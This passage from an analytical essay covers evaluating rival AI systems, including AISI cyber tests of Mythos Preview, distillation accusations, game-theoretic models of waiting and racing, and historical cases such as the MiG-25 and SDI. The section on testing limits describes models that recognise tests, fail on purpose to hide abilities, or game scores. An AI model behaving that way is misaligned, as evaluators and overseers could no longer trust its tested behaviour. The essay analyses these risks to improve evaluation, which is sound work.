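Such challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, of up to 100 million tokens each, at The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence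 of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the results on The Last Ones alone can't prove that the newer version was better. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely.

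The two versions also caused confusion outside AISI. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that they were relying on tests of the earlier version, for which this was roughly true. Project Glasswing's members had the stronger version. Analysts need to know which version was tested, and usually only the developer can tell them.

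### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Test results therefore usually show the least a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger limit.

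Tests can also fall short by being too easy. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare old models with new ones. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

Attackers can also try more than once. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. An average score doesn't show this. However, a real victim might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

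The lower bound applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A government could therefore use the same report to underestimate the model's skill and overestimate the danger to its own best-protected systems.

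Test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would then see the action in only 1% of trials. Running more trials of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

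A model could likewise hide an ability by failing on purpose. Its successes would still be real, but the lower bound they set on its ability could be far too low to be useful. The Hugging Face case suggests that agents aiming for a high score may also look for a way to get it without doing the task. Testers who don't notice will then credit them with an ability they haven't shown.

Access to a model helps outside testers evaluate it. Testers who have the weights can train the model further on the kind of task they are testing, which may bring out abilities it didn't show before. If they can read its reasoning, they may find mentions of the test there. AISI could see only what Anthropic let it see. Anthropic had refused access to Chinese officials, so they could only read the published results.

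### The MiG-25

The Soviet MiG-25 interceptor shows how far analysts can go wrong without access to the system they are studying. From 1965 a prototype set a series of records, including an average speed of about 2,980 km/h over a 500 km circuit in 1967. In July of that year the Soviet Union displayed the aircraft at an air show near Moscow. Western analysts studied photographs of its large wings, two tail fins and huge air intakes, and many concluded that it was a fast, agile, long-range fighter that might outclass anything the United States had. This fear helped win support for a new American fighter, the F-15.

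The records were real and the photographs were accurate, but the analysts made wrong assumptions about things they couldn't see, above all the aircraft's weight. How tightly an aircraft can turn depends partly on how much weight each square metre of wing carries. The MiG-25's wing area was about 61 square metres. If the aircraft had weighed 20 tonnes, each square metre would have carried about 330 kg, which would have suited an agile fighter. In fact, the MiG-25 had large wings because it was heavy. At roughly its full take-off weight of 36 tonnes, each square metre carried about 590 kg.

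On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by flying a MiG-25 to Hakodate, Japan. Japanese and American specialists took the aircraft apart before Japan returned it in crates. They found that it was made mostly of a nickel-steel alloy, though many in the West had expected much more titanium. The steel withstood the heat of high-speed flight but was heavy. The engines burned fuel quickly, which limited the aircraft's range. They could also destroy themselves above about 2.8 times the speed of sound. Israeli radar had tracked a MiG-25 at about 3.2 times the speed of sound in 1971, but that flight reportedly ruined the engines.

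The MiG-25 was good at what it was designed to do, climbing fast and shooting down high-flying bombers and reconnaissance aircraft, but poor at close combat. Its records showed what a specially prepared aircraft could do at its best, and analysts had treated them as evidence of what ordinary squadrons could do every day. An owner's demonstrations similarly tend to overstate how reliable a system is because the owner shows only the best results, whereas outsiders' tests tend to understate its abilities because outsiders don't know how to get the best from it.

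Inspection could also mislead people. Some Western commentators mistook the vacuum tubes in the aircraft's electronics for proof of Soviet backwardness, though the tubes coped well with heat and helped to give it an exceptionally powerful radar. The inspection also became less useful because the Soviet Union soon fitted MiG-25s with a new radar that could find targets flying below them, which the captured aircraft could not do.

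### From studying to copying

The step from studying to copying is much shorter for an AI system than for a captured aircraft. After engineers take an aircraft apart, they still have to build a factory before they can copy it.

Researchers who replicate a system, rebuilding it from its published description, can check its developer's claims and also acquire its methods. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used its training method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30. This confirmed that the method could work and gave the researchers a working version of it, but it did not confirm what DeepSeek said it had spent on V3.

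Distillation goes further, because the answers an analyst collects to find out what a model can do can also be used to train another model. Testing and distillation differ partly in scale. Parikh's fingerprint needs only forty short answers, whereas Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But a thorough test can also be large. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones could use up to a billion tokens in total, and American agencies accuse the Chinese developers of extracting billions. An evaluator differs from a copier mainly in what it does with the answers, which the model's owner can't see.

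### The accusation against Moonshot AI

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies US-China competition, told the Senate that month that there was strong evidence Chinese companies were doing this.

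Six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios said, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot did not reply when CyberScoop asked for comment. Moonshot's website acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 overall, which is consistent with the charge but also with Moonshot having developed K3 without distilling Fable.

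On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train the earlier K2. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

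Beijing again rejected the accusations. Its Commerce Ministry had claimed in July that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Curierul Național. After the advisory, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the American allegations were still contested.

The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported distillation campaigns against their own models, and they can see their own account records. In *Frontier models need only one text*, the AI judges often attributed texts by new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI. One would expect this if the models' developers had trained them on Claude's and GPT's answers, but also if they had trained them on web pages full of such answers, as DeepSeek says happened with V3. Together, this evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers have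 distilled American models on a large scale.

The charge about K3 and Fable 5 depends much more on trust in the American government. Anthropic published the safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last five weeks of K3's development. Five weeks is enough time to refine a model, but Fable's answers can hardly account for most of the training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

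Some of the models named in the advisory don't fit its dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the first versions of R1 and V3 had come out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant a later version, but the period they give would still be wrong. The mistake doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to accept every item on the agencies' lists.

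A rival trying to judge Moonshot needs to know how much of K3's ability comes from Fable. If it comes largely from American models, Moonshot may fall behind once it loses access to them, and K3's scores are higher than Moonshot could achieve alone. If distillation made only minor improvements, cutting off access will make little difference. Nobody has published a measurement that would show which is the case.

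The recommended defences could also spoil honest analysis. The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and suggest sending such users to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use. A large automated test can produce the same signs. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model through ordinary accounts might unknowingly receive a weaker model's answers and underestimate the American lead.

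## Waiting before responding

Testing an unknown AI system before responding takes time, but the delay can be worthwhile if the state or developer learns something from it. It may also hope to learn from others, such as an allied government that runs the tests or a rival that tries the technology first. Or it may put off the decision and learn nothing. An outside observer would see no response in any of these cases.

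### The value of a test

Under the action rule, responding now gains *pB* − *C* on average, where *p* is the probability that the system is what it seems, *B* is the loss that responding averts, and *C* is the loss that responding causes.

Suppose the actor could instead wait for a conclusive test. If the system proves real, the delay will have done some harm, L, and the actor will gain B − L − C by responding then. If the system is not what it seemed, the actor does nothing and saves C. Waiting is therefore worth

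*p*(B − L − C)

This is more than *p*B − C when

(1 − *p*)C > *p*L

The left side is the expected loss from responding to a false alarm, and the right side is the expected harm from responding late to a real threat.

If B = 30 and C = 10, the actor should wait at *p* = 0.4 when L is below 15. At *p* = 8/11, the ministry's estimate after the foreign system passed its test, the actor should wait only when L is below 3.75. If L is 5, the expected gains are as follows.

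| *p* | Respond now | Wait for a conclusive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8/11 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

An actor that estimates the probability at 0.25 is below its threshold for acting, but it should still arrange the test. Delay without a test is worth much less. If an actor with an estimate of 0.4 waited, learned nothing and then responded anyway, its expected gain would be 0.4 × 25 − 10 = 0, compared with 2 if it had responded at once.

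Waiting is also less valuable if the actor can undo its response. Suppose it could recover half of C after a false alarm, for example by selling the chips it had bought. At a probability of 0.4, it should then wait only if L is below 7.5.

Most tests are less than conclusive. The ministry's test passed 80% of real systems and 10% of false ones. If an actor at 0.4 responds only after a pass, waiting is worth

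0.4 × 0.8 × (20 − L) − 0.6 × 0.1 × 10

When L is 5, this equals 4.2, compared with 6 for a conclusive test. The longest delay worth accepting falls from 15 to about 11.9.

When the probability is 8/11, a second independent test of the same quality does not justify a delay. A failed test would lower the probability to 37%, which is still above the action threshold of one third, so the actor should respond whatever the result. Before waiting for more evidence, an actor should ask whether any likely result would change its decision.

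### Learning from what others do

If running the test lowers the payoff by 3, an actor at 0.4 with L at 5 expects to gain 3 by running it and 6 by reading somebody else's results. Two allied governments might therefore each wait for the other to run the test, and neither would learn anything.

Other actors' decisions can also be evidence. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite Krieger's (2021) finding that drug companies are more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology gives up, even though the rival's exit leaves them in less danger of being beaten. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models what happens when everyone hopes to learn by watching everyone else.

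The following example is a two-player version of one in Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. Two developers are each considering a new training method that costs 60 to adopt, has an even chance of working, and is worth 100 if it works. Each developer has run a private trial, which goes well 70% of the time if the method works and 30% if it doesn't.

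A developer whose trial went well puts the chance at 70% and expects to gain 10 by adopting the method now. If it knew the other trial had also gone well, it would put the chance at 84% and expect to gain 24.5. If it knew the other trial had gone badly, its estimate would return to 50% and it should drop the method.

A developer whose trial went well can wait to see whether the other developer adopts, which would show that the other trial went well too. The delay reduces any gain by a tenth. There is a 58% chance that the other trial went well, and adopting is worth 24.5 if both did. If developers with good trials always adopted at once, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.58 × 24.5, or about 12.8, compared with 10 for adopting at once. But if both waited, neither would learn anything from the other. In equilibrium, a developer with a good trial adopts at once with a probability of 78%, which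 makes waiting worth 10 too. The developers gain no more than they would if they couldn't see each other, because the loss from delay cancels the benefit of what they learn.

The developers can also misread each other. If both trials went well, there is about a 5% chance that both developers hold back. Each then takes the other's inaction as a sign that the other's trial went badly, and neither ever adopts a method that probably works. Governments that have each seen a little evidence of an unknown system could make the same mistake by taking one another's calm as reassurance.

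Chamley and Gale found that, with many players, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. Adding more players only increases the number who wait. Very quick reactions make the outcome worse because the game then ends almost immediately, and investment can collapse as everyone follows everyone else.

### The fear of being pre-empted

Chamley and Gale assume that no player gains or loses directly from what the others do, but in a race, an actor that waits may lose the prize. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that would do better to adopt a technology later but gain by adopting it before a rival.

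Suppose that moving first in month *t* is worth *t*, up to a maximum of 48 in month 48, and that moving second is always worth 20. A firm without a rival would wait until month 48. If it has a rival that plans to move then, it should move in month 47. The rival can anticipate this and choose month 46, and so on back to month 20, when moving first is worth no more than moving second. The fear of being second removes the gain from waiting, and both firms end up with 20. Fudenberg and Tirole prove that this process makes the leader's and follower's profits equal when there are two firms, but not always when there are more.

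They also found that both firms can wait if the gain from moving first is small enough. Suppose the rival could copy so quickly that moving first was never worth more than 30, while both firms would get 34 by moving together in month 48. Neither would then have a reason to move early. Fast copying can make it safer to wait, although it also reduces the reward for inventing.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, nothing about the rival is hidden. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an invention in secret until one of them ends the game, for example by applying for a patent. Each firm knows only its own progress and that its rival has not yet moved. Because neither knows whether the other is close, the fear of pre-emption is weaker, and under some technical conditions the firms wait longer than they would if progress were public.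 Firms that expect their results to leak are more eager to patent smaller advances.

The fear still grows with time, because both firms become willing to move with less and less progress. Suppose a firm's rival would move once its progress reached 80. It hasn't moved, so its progress must be below 80, and every level below that is equally likely. If the threshold falls by 4 points a month, there is a 5% chance that the rival will move in the next month. Once the threshold has fallen to 40, the chance is 10%, even without counting any new progress the rival makes.

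These assumptions separate the three models.

| | Gain from waiting | Gain from moving first | What players see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamley and Gale | Others' choices reveal information | None | Past moves |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | Adoption becomes cheaper | Yes | Past moves, with nothing else hidden |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | The player's own invention improves | Yes | Their own progress, and whether the rival has moved |

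An actor facing an unknown AI system may have reasons both to wait and to hurry. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models a case in which the first firm to invest wins a larger market share, while the second learns from the first one's experience. The firms either rush to invest first or enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to invest. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find similar waiting among firms in a dangerous race, where each would like to be the second to stop.

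An actor may not know whether it has a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) examines a game in which a competitor reveals its existence only by moving, which ends the game. It finds that competitive pressure does not simply build up over time, and that secrecy tends to leave the players with more of the profit than an open contest would. An actor that discovers a hidden rival loses this protection, so the discovery could make it hurry.

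### Britain's reply to La Gloire

In March 1858 France ordered La Gloire and two sister ships, wooden steam warships covered with iron plates. Britain soon knew a good deal about them. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Claremont visited the Toulon shipyard and saw trials in which cannon shot split the plates but did not go through them.

Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of British warships, at first expected armoured ships to be unstable in heavy seas. He later explained that Britain had not moved first because a costly new type of ship would make its very large wooden fleet obsolete. In his view, Britain should change only when another navy forced it to, as France now had. The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859. When Warrior entered service in the summer of 1861, it was nearly twice the size of France's La Gloire and had an iron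 hull, which carried armour better than wood and did not rot behind the plates.

Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that British leaders deliberately let France build ironclads first because they knew that Britain's shipyards could outbuild France's. From 1859 to mid-1861, they followed French progress through good intelligence, tested guns and armour, and ordered six ironclads to match six French ones. They also decided to fortify the naval dockyards, which La Gloire and its sister ships were designed to attack. When France ordered ten more ironclads in 1860, the Duke of Somerset, who headed the Admiralty, resisted his colleagues' demands for hasty measures.

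Britain responded in mid-1861 by starting to convert five unfinished wooden battleships to ironclads and ordering large iron frigates. By 1864 it was clearly superior at sea, and the trials had given it plates at least 25% stronger than French ones and a new six-ton gun that could pierce any French armour. Napoleon III gave up the contest.

Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, thinks Britain took a larger risk than this suggests. In early 1861 the naval members of the Admiralty's board feared that the French might control the Channel by the spring of 1862. Yet Britain had designed Warrior to sail anywhere in the world, and had left its bow and stern without armour. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". An improved version, Achilles, was not ready until November 1864, and Fuller argues that the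 time spent building such large ships left Britain vulnerable for longer.

According to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, France had five ironclads in commission each year from 1862 to 1864, while Britain had four, then five, then eleven. The figures are rough, since they include a British ironclad in 1860, before *Warrior* was finished. They suggest that Britain was exposed for a year or two but never far behind.

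Lambert's account of a deliberate wait is more convincing for the period after Warrior was ordered than for the months before. Walker had misjudged La Gloire, and according to Breemer, the previous head of the Admiralty was "mortified and vexed" at having fallen behind. Britain could absorb the mistake because it made more than four times as much iron as France and still had its wooden fleet. French yards did not finish the ironclads ordered in 1860 until 1865 to 1867. In the waiting rule, L was small, but it would have been much larger if Napoleon had attacked in 1862.

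### The Soviet assessment of the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States and could not count on catching up if it waited. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that could stop nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) explored ideas such as lasers in orbit. Soviet leaders did not know whether such defences would work, or whether the United States wanted them for protection or to make a first strike safer.

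A group of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov studied space-based missile defence in 1983 and 1984 and concluded that it could not stop a large attack. They found that the Soviet Union could overcome such a defence at a small fraction of its cost, using decoys, anti-satellite weapons, and missiles whose engines burned out sooner, leaving less time to hit them. Soviet researchers had also worked on laser weapons for years, with disappointing results.

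Cheap countermeasures can make up for a smaller economy. If every rouble spent on decoys forced the United States to spend the equivalent of five on defence, a Soviet economy half the size of the American one would carry only two fifths of the burden, relative to its size. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, accepted this logic in 1985 when he said that the United States should deploy a defence only if expanding it cost less than expanding the attack.

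Countermeasures could also be quicker to build than the defence. If the defence needed fifteen years and the countermeasures five, the Soviet Union could watch for ten years before starting on them and still have them ready in time. A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 1987 that just judging whether lasers and particle beams could provide such a defence would take at least a decade of research.

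The Soviet government only partly followed the scientists' advice. In 1985 it approved its own large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. In May 1987 it launched a prototype of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit. Mikhail Gorbachev also tried for months to make limits on SDI a condition of any major arms agreement. He dropped this condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles only in February 1987. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without having put a defence in space.

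Historians disagree about what SDI achieved. Some former American officials credit it with convincing Soviet leaders that they could no longer afford to compete. Pavel Podvig uses Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) to argue that it mainly made arms control harder, and that the Soviet Union soon found ways to avoid a technological race. The scientists' early assessment supports his second point, since Soviet leaders knew of a cheap countermeasure almost from the start. Their own space programmes show that a government may hesitate to rely on such a countermeasure even when its experts think it would work.

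### Fast following in AI

A developer or government can wait for a rival's breakthrough and then quickly copy it, as Britain did with ironclads. Followers in AI have been quick so far. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and most estimates put the best Chinese models of 2026 about three to eight months behind. But such followers keep developing their own technology while they wait. DeepSeek could respond to o1 because it had already trained V3.

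Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that American strategy should depend on three questions: how far AI will advance, how easy it is to catch up, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Followers may catch up easily through theft, distillation or clever training on older chips, but they may struggle if the frontier depends on hardware, data and expertise that nobody can copy quickly. Even where copying is easy, according to the essay, a rival that reaches the frontier first may have a short period in which others are vulnerable. The essay recommends continuing to invest at the frontier while strengthening defences.

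Most of the evidence for fast following comes from years when leading developers sold their best models to almost anyone. Followers can't distill a model that its developer withholds, so Founder Park, in the commentary ChinaTalk translated, called the expectation that Chinese companies would soon catch up an illusion created by that period.

Suppose a follower needs four months with a released model to match it. The follower trails by five months if the leader releases each model one month after finishing it, and by a year if the leader waits eight months, unless the follower catches up sooner through its own research. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was further behind the withheld Mythos Preview than behind the publicly available GPT-5.5, as this reasoning would predict. But that may be because Mythos was the stronger model, so the result doesn't show that withholding it widened the gap.

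Founder Park recognised that commercial pressure might prevent developers from withholding their best models, since they need revenue from customers to fund their research. Project Glasswing suggests a compromise, in which a developer sells its best model to selected customers and withholds it from anyone likely to copy it.

The other objection is that AI could speed up AI research. According to the Kritik Bakis essay, some people argue that a lead could then reinforce itself until catching up became impossible, though the essay treats this as an extreme case. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its model makes its research 50% faster, while the follower's weaker model makes its research 20% faster. After a year, the leader will have done 18 months' work at the old pace and the follower 14.4, so the gap will have grown from 6 months of work to 9.6.

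The gap in capability will grow, but the lag in time will hardly seem to have changed. Because the leader now moves faster, it will have passed the follower's current level only 6.4 months earlier. Evaluators who report lags in calendar months could therefore miss most of the growing gap.

A follower can account for uncertainty about catching up in the waiting rule. Suppose the harm from delay would be 2 if catching up stays easy and 18 if it becomes hard. If *h* is the probability that it becomes hard, the expected harm is 2 + 16*h*. With B = 30 and C = 10 as before, an actor at *p* = 0.4 should wait for a conclusive test if *h* is below about 81%. An actor at *p* = 8/11 should wait only if *h* is below about 11%, so even a modest chance that leaders will close off their best systems would justify responding now.

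## Speeding up and cutting safety

An actor for whom waiting is too risky may speed up its own development. It can hire more researchers and buy more chips without necessarily making its system less safe. But new staff and chips take months to arrive, and the quickest way to save time is often to test less. A developer that has just learned of a strong rival has to decide how careful it can still be, and its rival faces the same decision.

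### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *x*, fixed for the race, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner then uses its system, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

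Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.8, and another has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4. Subtracting safety from capability gives them performances of 0.7 and 0.8. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and there is a 60% chance that its victory ends in disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins. When η is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

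### Two rivals who know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if

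(1 − η)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which means that *s* can be at most Δ/η. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/η)

At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. It takes every precaution only if its lead is at least 0.9.

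In this equilibrium the leader wins, but the laggard's readiness to take risks forces the leader to be careless. At a gap of 0.45, the laggard's safety level is only 0.05, which raises its performance to match the leader's. If the leader were any more cautious, the laggard would win.

A given lead is safer when enmity is lower. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, the risk is 67% at an enmity of 0.9. At an enmity of 0.3 the risk is zero, because the laggard would rather let a careful rival win than take risks to win.

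### How information changes the risk

Competitors seldom know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: neither team knows either team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own capability (private information); or both teams know both capabilities (public information). In the following example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

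If neither team knows its own capability, both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would overtake its rival only when it was behind by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/2. Each extra win is worth *s*, so the team would gain *s*ε/2. But it would also raise the chance of disaster by ε in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it would lose ε/2. Since *s* is at most 1, the gain is never more than the loss, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

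With private information, a team of capability *x* has an *x*/2 chance of being the more capable one, and in equilibrium its safety level is also *x*/2. Cutting its safety by ε would let it beat rivals up to 2ε more capable, raising its chance of winning by ε. The gain would be ε times its safety level, or ε*x*/2. The loss would be ε times its existing chance of winning, which is the same amount, so it has no reason to change. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones because lower safety hurts a team only if it wins, and weak teams are less likely to win. The more capable team wins, and its average capability is 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33.3%.

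With public information, the leader's safety level equals the gap Δ, up to a maximum of 1. Small gaps are more common than large ones. Their probability density is (2 − Δ)/2, so the average risk is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

or 41.7%.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information. In the example, most of the increase in risk comes from each team learning its own capability, which raises the risk from zero to 33.3%. Learning the rival's capability adds another 8.3 percentage points on average.

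Individual cases can differ greatly from the average, and news of a rival is most dangerous when it shows that the race is close. If a team with a capability of 1.5 knows only its own capability and wins, the risk is 25%. The risk rises to 90% if both teams learn that the rival's capability is 1.4, but falls to zero if they learn that it is 0.5.

The results also depend on how widely capabilities vary, because a team can gain at most 1 unit of performance by dropping all its precautions.

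| Capabilities range from 0 to | Neither capability known | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

When information is private, the winner is careless only if both teams are weak, but when it is public, the winner is careless whenever the teams are close in strength, even if both are strong. Doubling the range of possible strengths from 2 to 4 cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter of what it was, but cuts the chance that they are close only to about half.

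Public information can also be safer. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 66.7% with public information and 77.8% with private.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, capabilities from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, the risks in the three conditions are 60%, 66.7% and 67.2%. The exception is a race with private information in which capabilities vary widely. If they range from 0 to 10, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak.

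In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest condition in their model, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 constantly test their own systems and see their rivals' scores within days of a release, so they have moved towards the model's public-information condition.

### When luck decides part of the race

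In this first model, the team with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, allow for luck. If two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is decisiveness. A state that performs better by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

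Luck reduces the reward for carelessness. Suppose two states are equally capable and both know it. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is better than a rival's safe victory by η*s*, and the cut costs the state ε/2 through the greater chance of disaster when it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = 2/(*m*η)

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 5, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.44. The table compares the risk of disaster at that level of luck with the risk when the better performer always wins.

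| Gap in capability | *m* = 5 | No luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 50% |

Luck makes close races much safer but hardly changes the risk when the gap is wide. This helps explain why public information can become safer than private information. Public information is dangerous mainly because it reveals close races, and luck reduces the risk most in those races. A state that knows it is far behind also has little reason to take risks. With private information, a weak state doesn't know whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak, so it keeps cutting safety and sometimes wins by luck.

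Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Private information was riskier than public information when *m* was below about 6, and less risky above that. Without luck, the risk is about 49% either way, so in this example the decisiveness of the race matters more than whether information is private or public.

The paper also prints a condition for public information to be riskier when there is no luck, but it seems to contain an error. If capabilities range from 0 to μ, and μ is at least η + 1, integrating the equilibrium risks gives

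μ > ((η + 1)² + η²) / 3η

The printed version has (η + 1)³ instead of (η + 1)². With the cube, public information would be riskier at an enmity of 1 only when μ is above 3, but at a μ of 2 the risk is already 41.7% with public information and 33.3% without it.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Most leading developers are improving similar methods, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but R1 showed that a small company with weaker chips can come close to the leaders.

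### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The two governments knew of each other's satellite programmes, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the launch as a shift to public information in a close race, which should make the competitors less careful.

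The American response to Sputnik broadly fits this pattern. Five days after the launch, the White House announced that the Navy's Vanguard programme would launch a small satellite in December. The engineers had planned that flight as the first test of the rocket with all three stages live. On 6 December, with the press watching, the rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded. The Army launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958.

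The United States lost a rocket and a good deal of prestige, but the failure endangered nobody else, so Sputnik is a clearer example of a government hurrying than of one risking a shared disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was less risky than many others. They mention the Challenger disaster of 1986, but that happened seventeen years after the first Moon landing. The Soviet flight of Soyuz 1 in April 1967 is a better example of cutting safety during the race. Officials launched it after uncrewed test flights had gone badly, and its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, died when the parachute failed.

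The paper also uses the missile gap, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and hurried, as an example of private information. But the Soviet Union used the same basic rocket to launch Sputnik and to carry its first intercontinental warheads, and American officials learned about both within weeks. Whether information counts as public or private depends partly on how the researcher divides up the events. A researcher who already knows how each race turned out can easily choose the division that fits the model.

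### The Alsos mission

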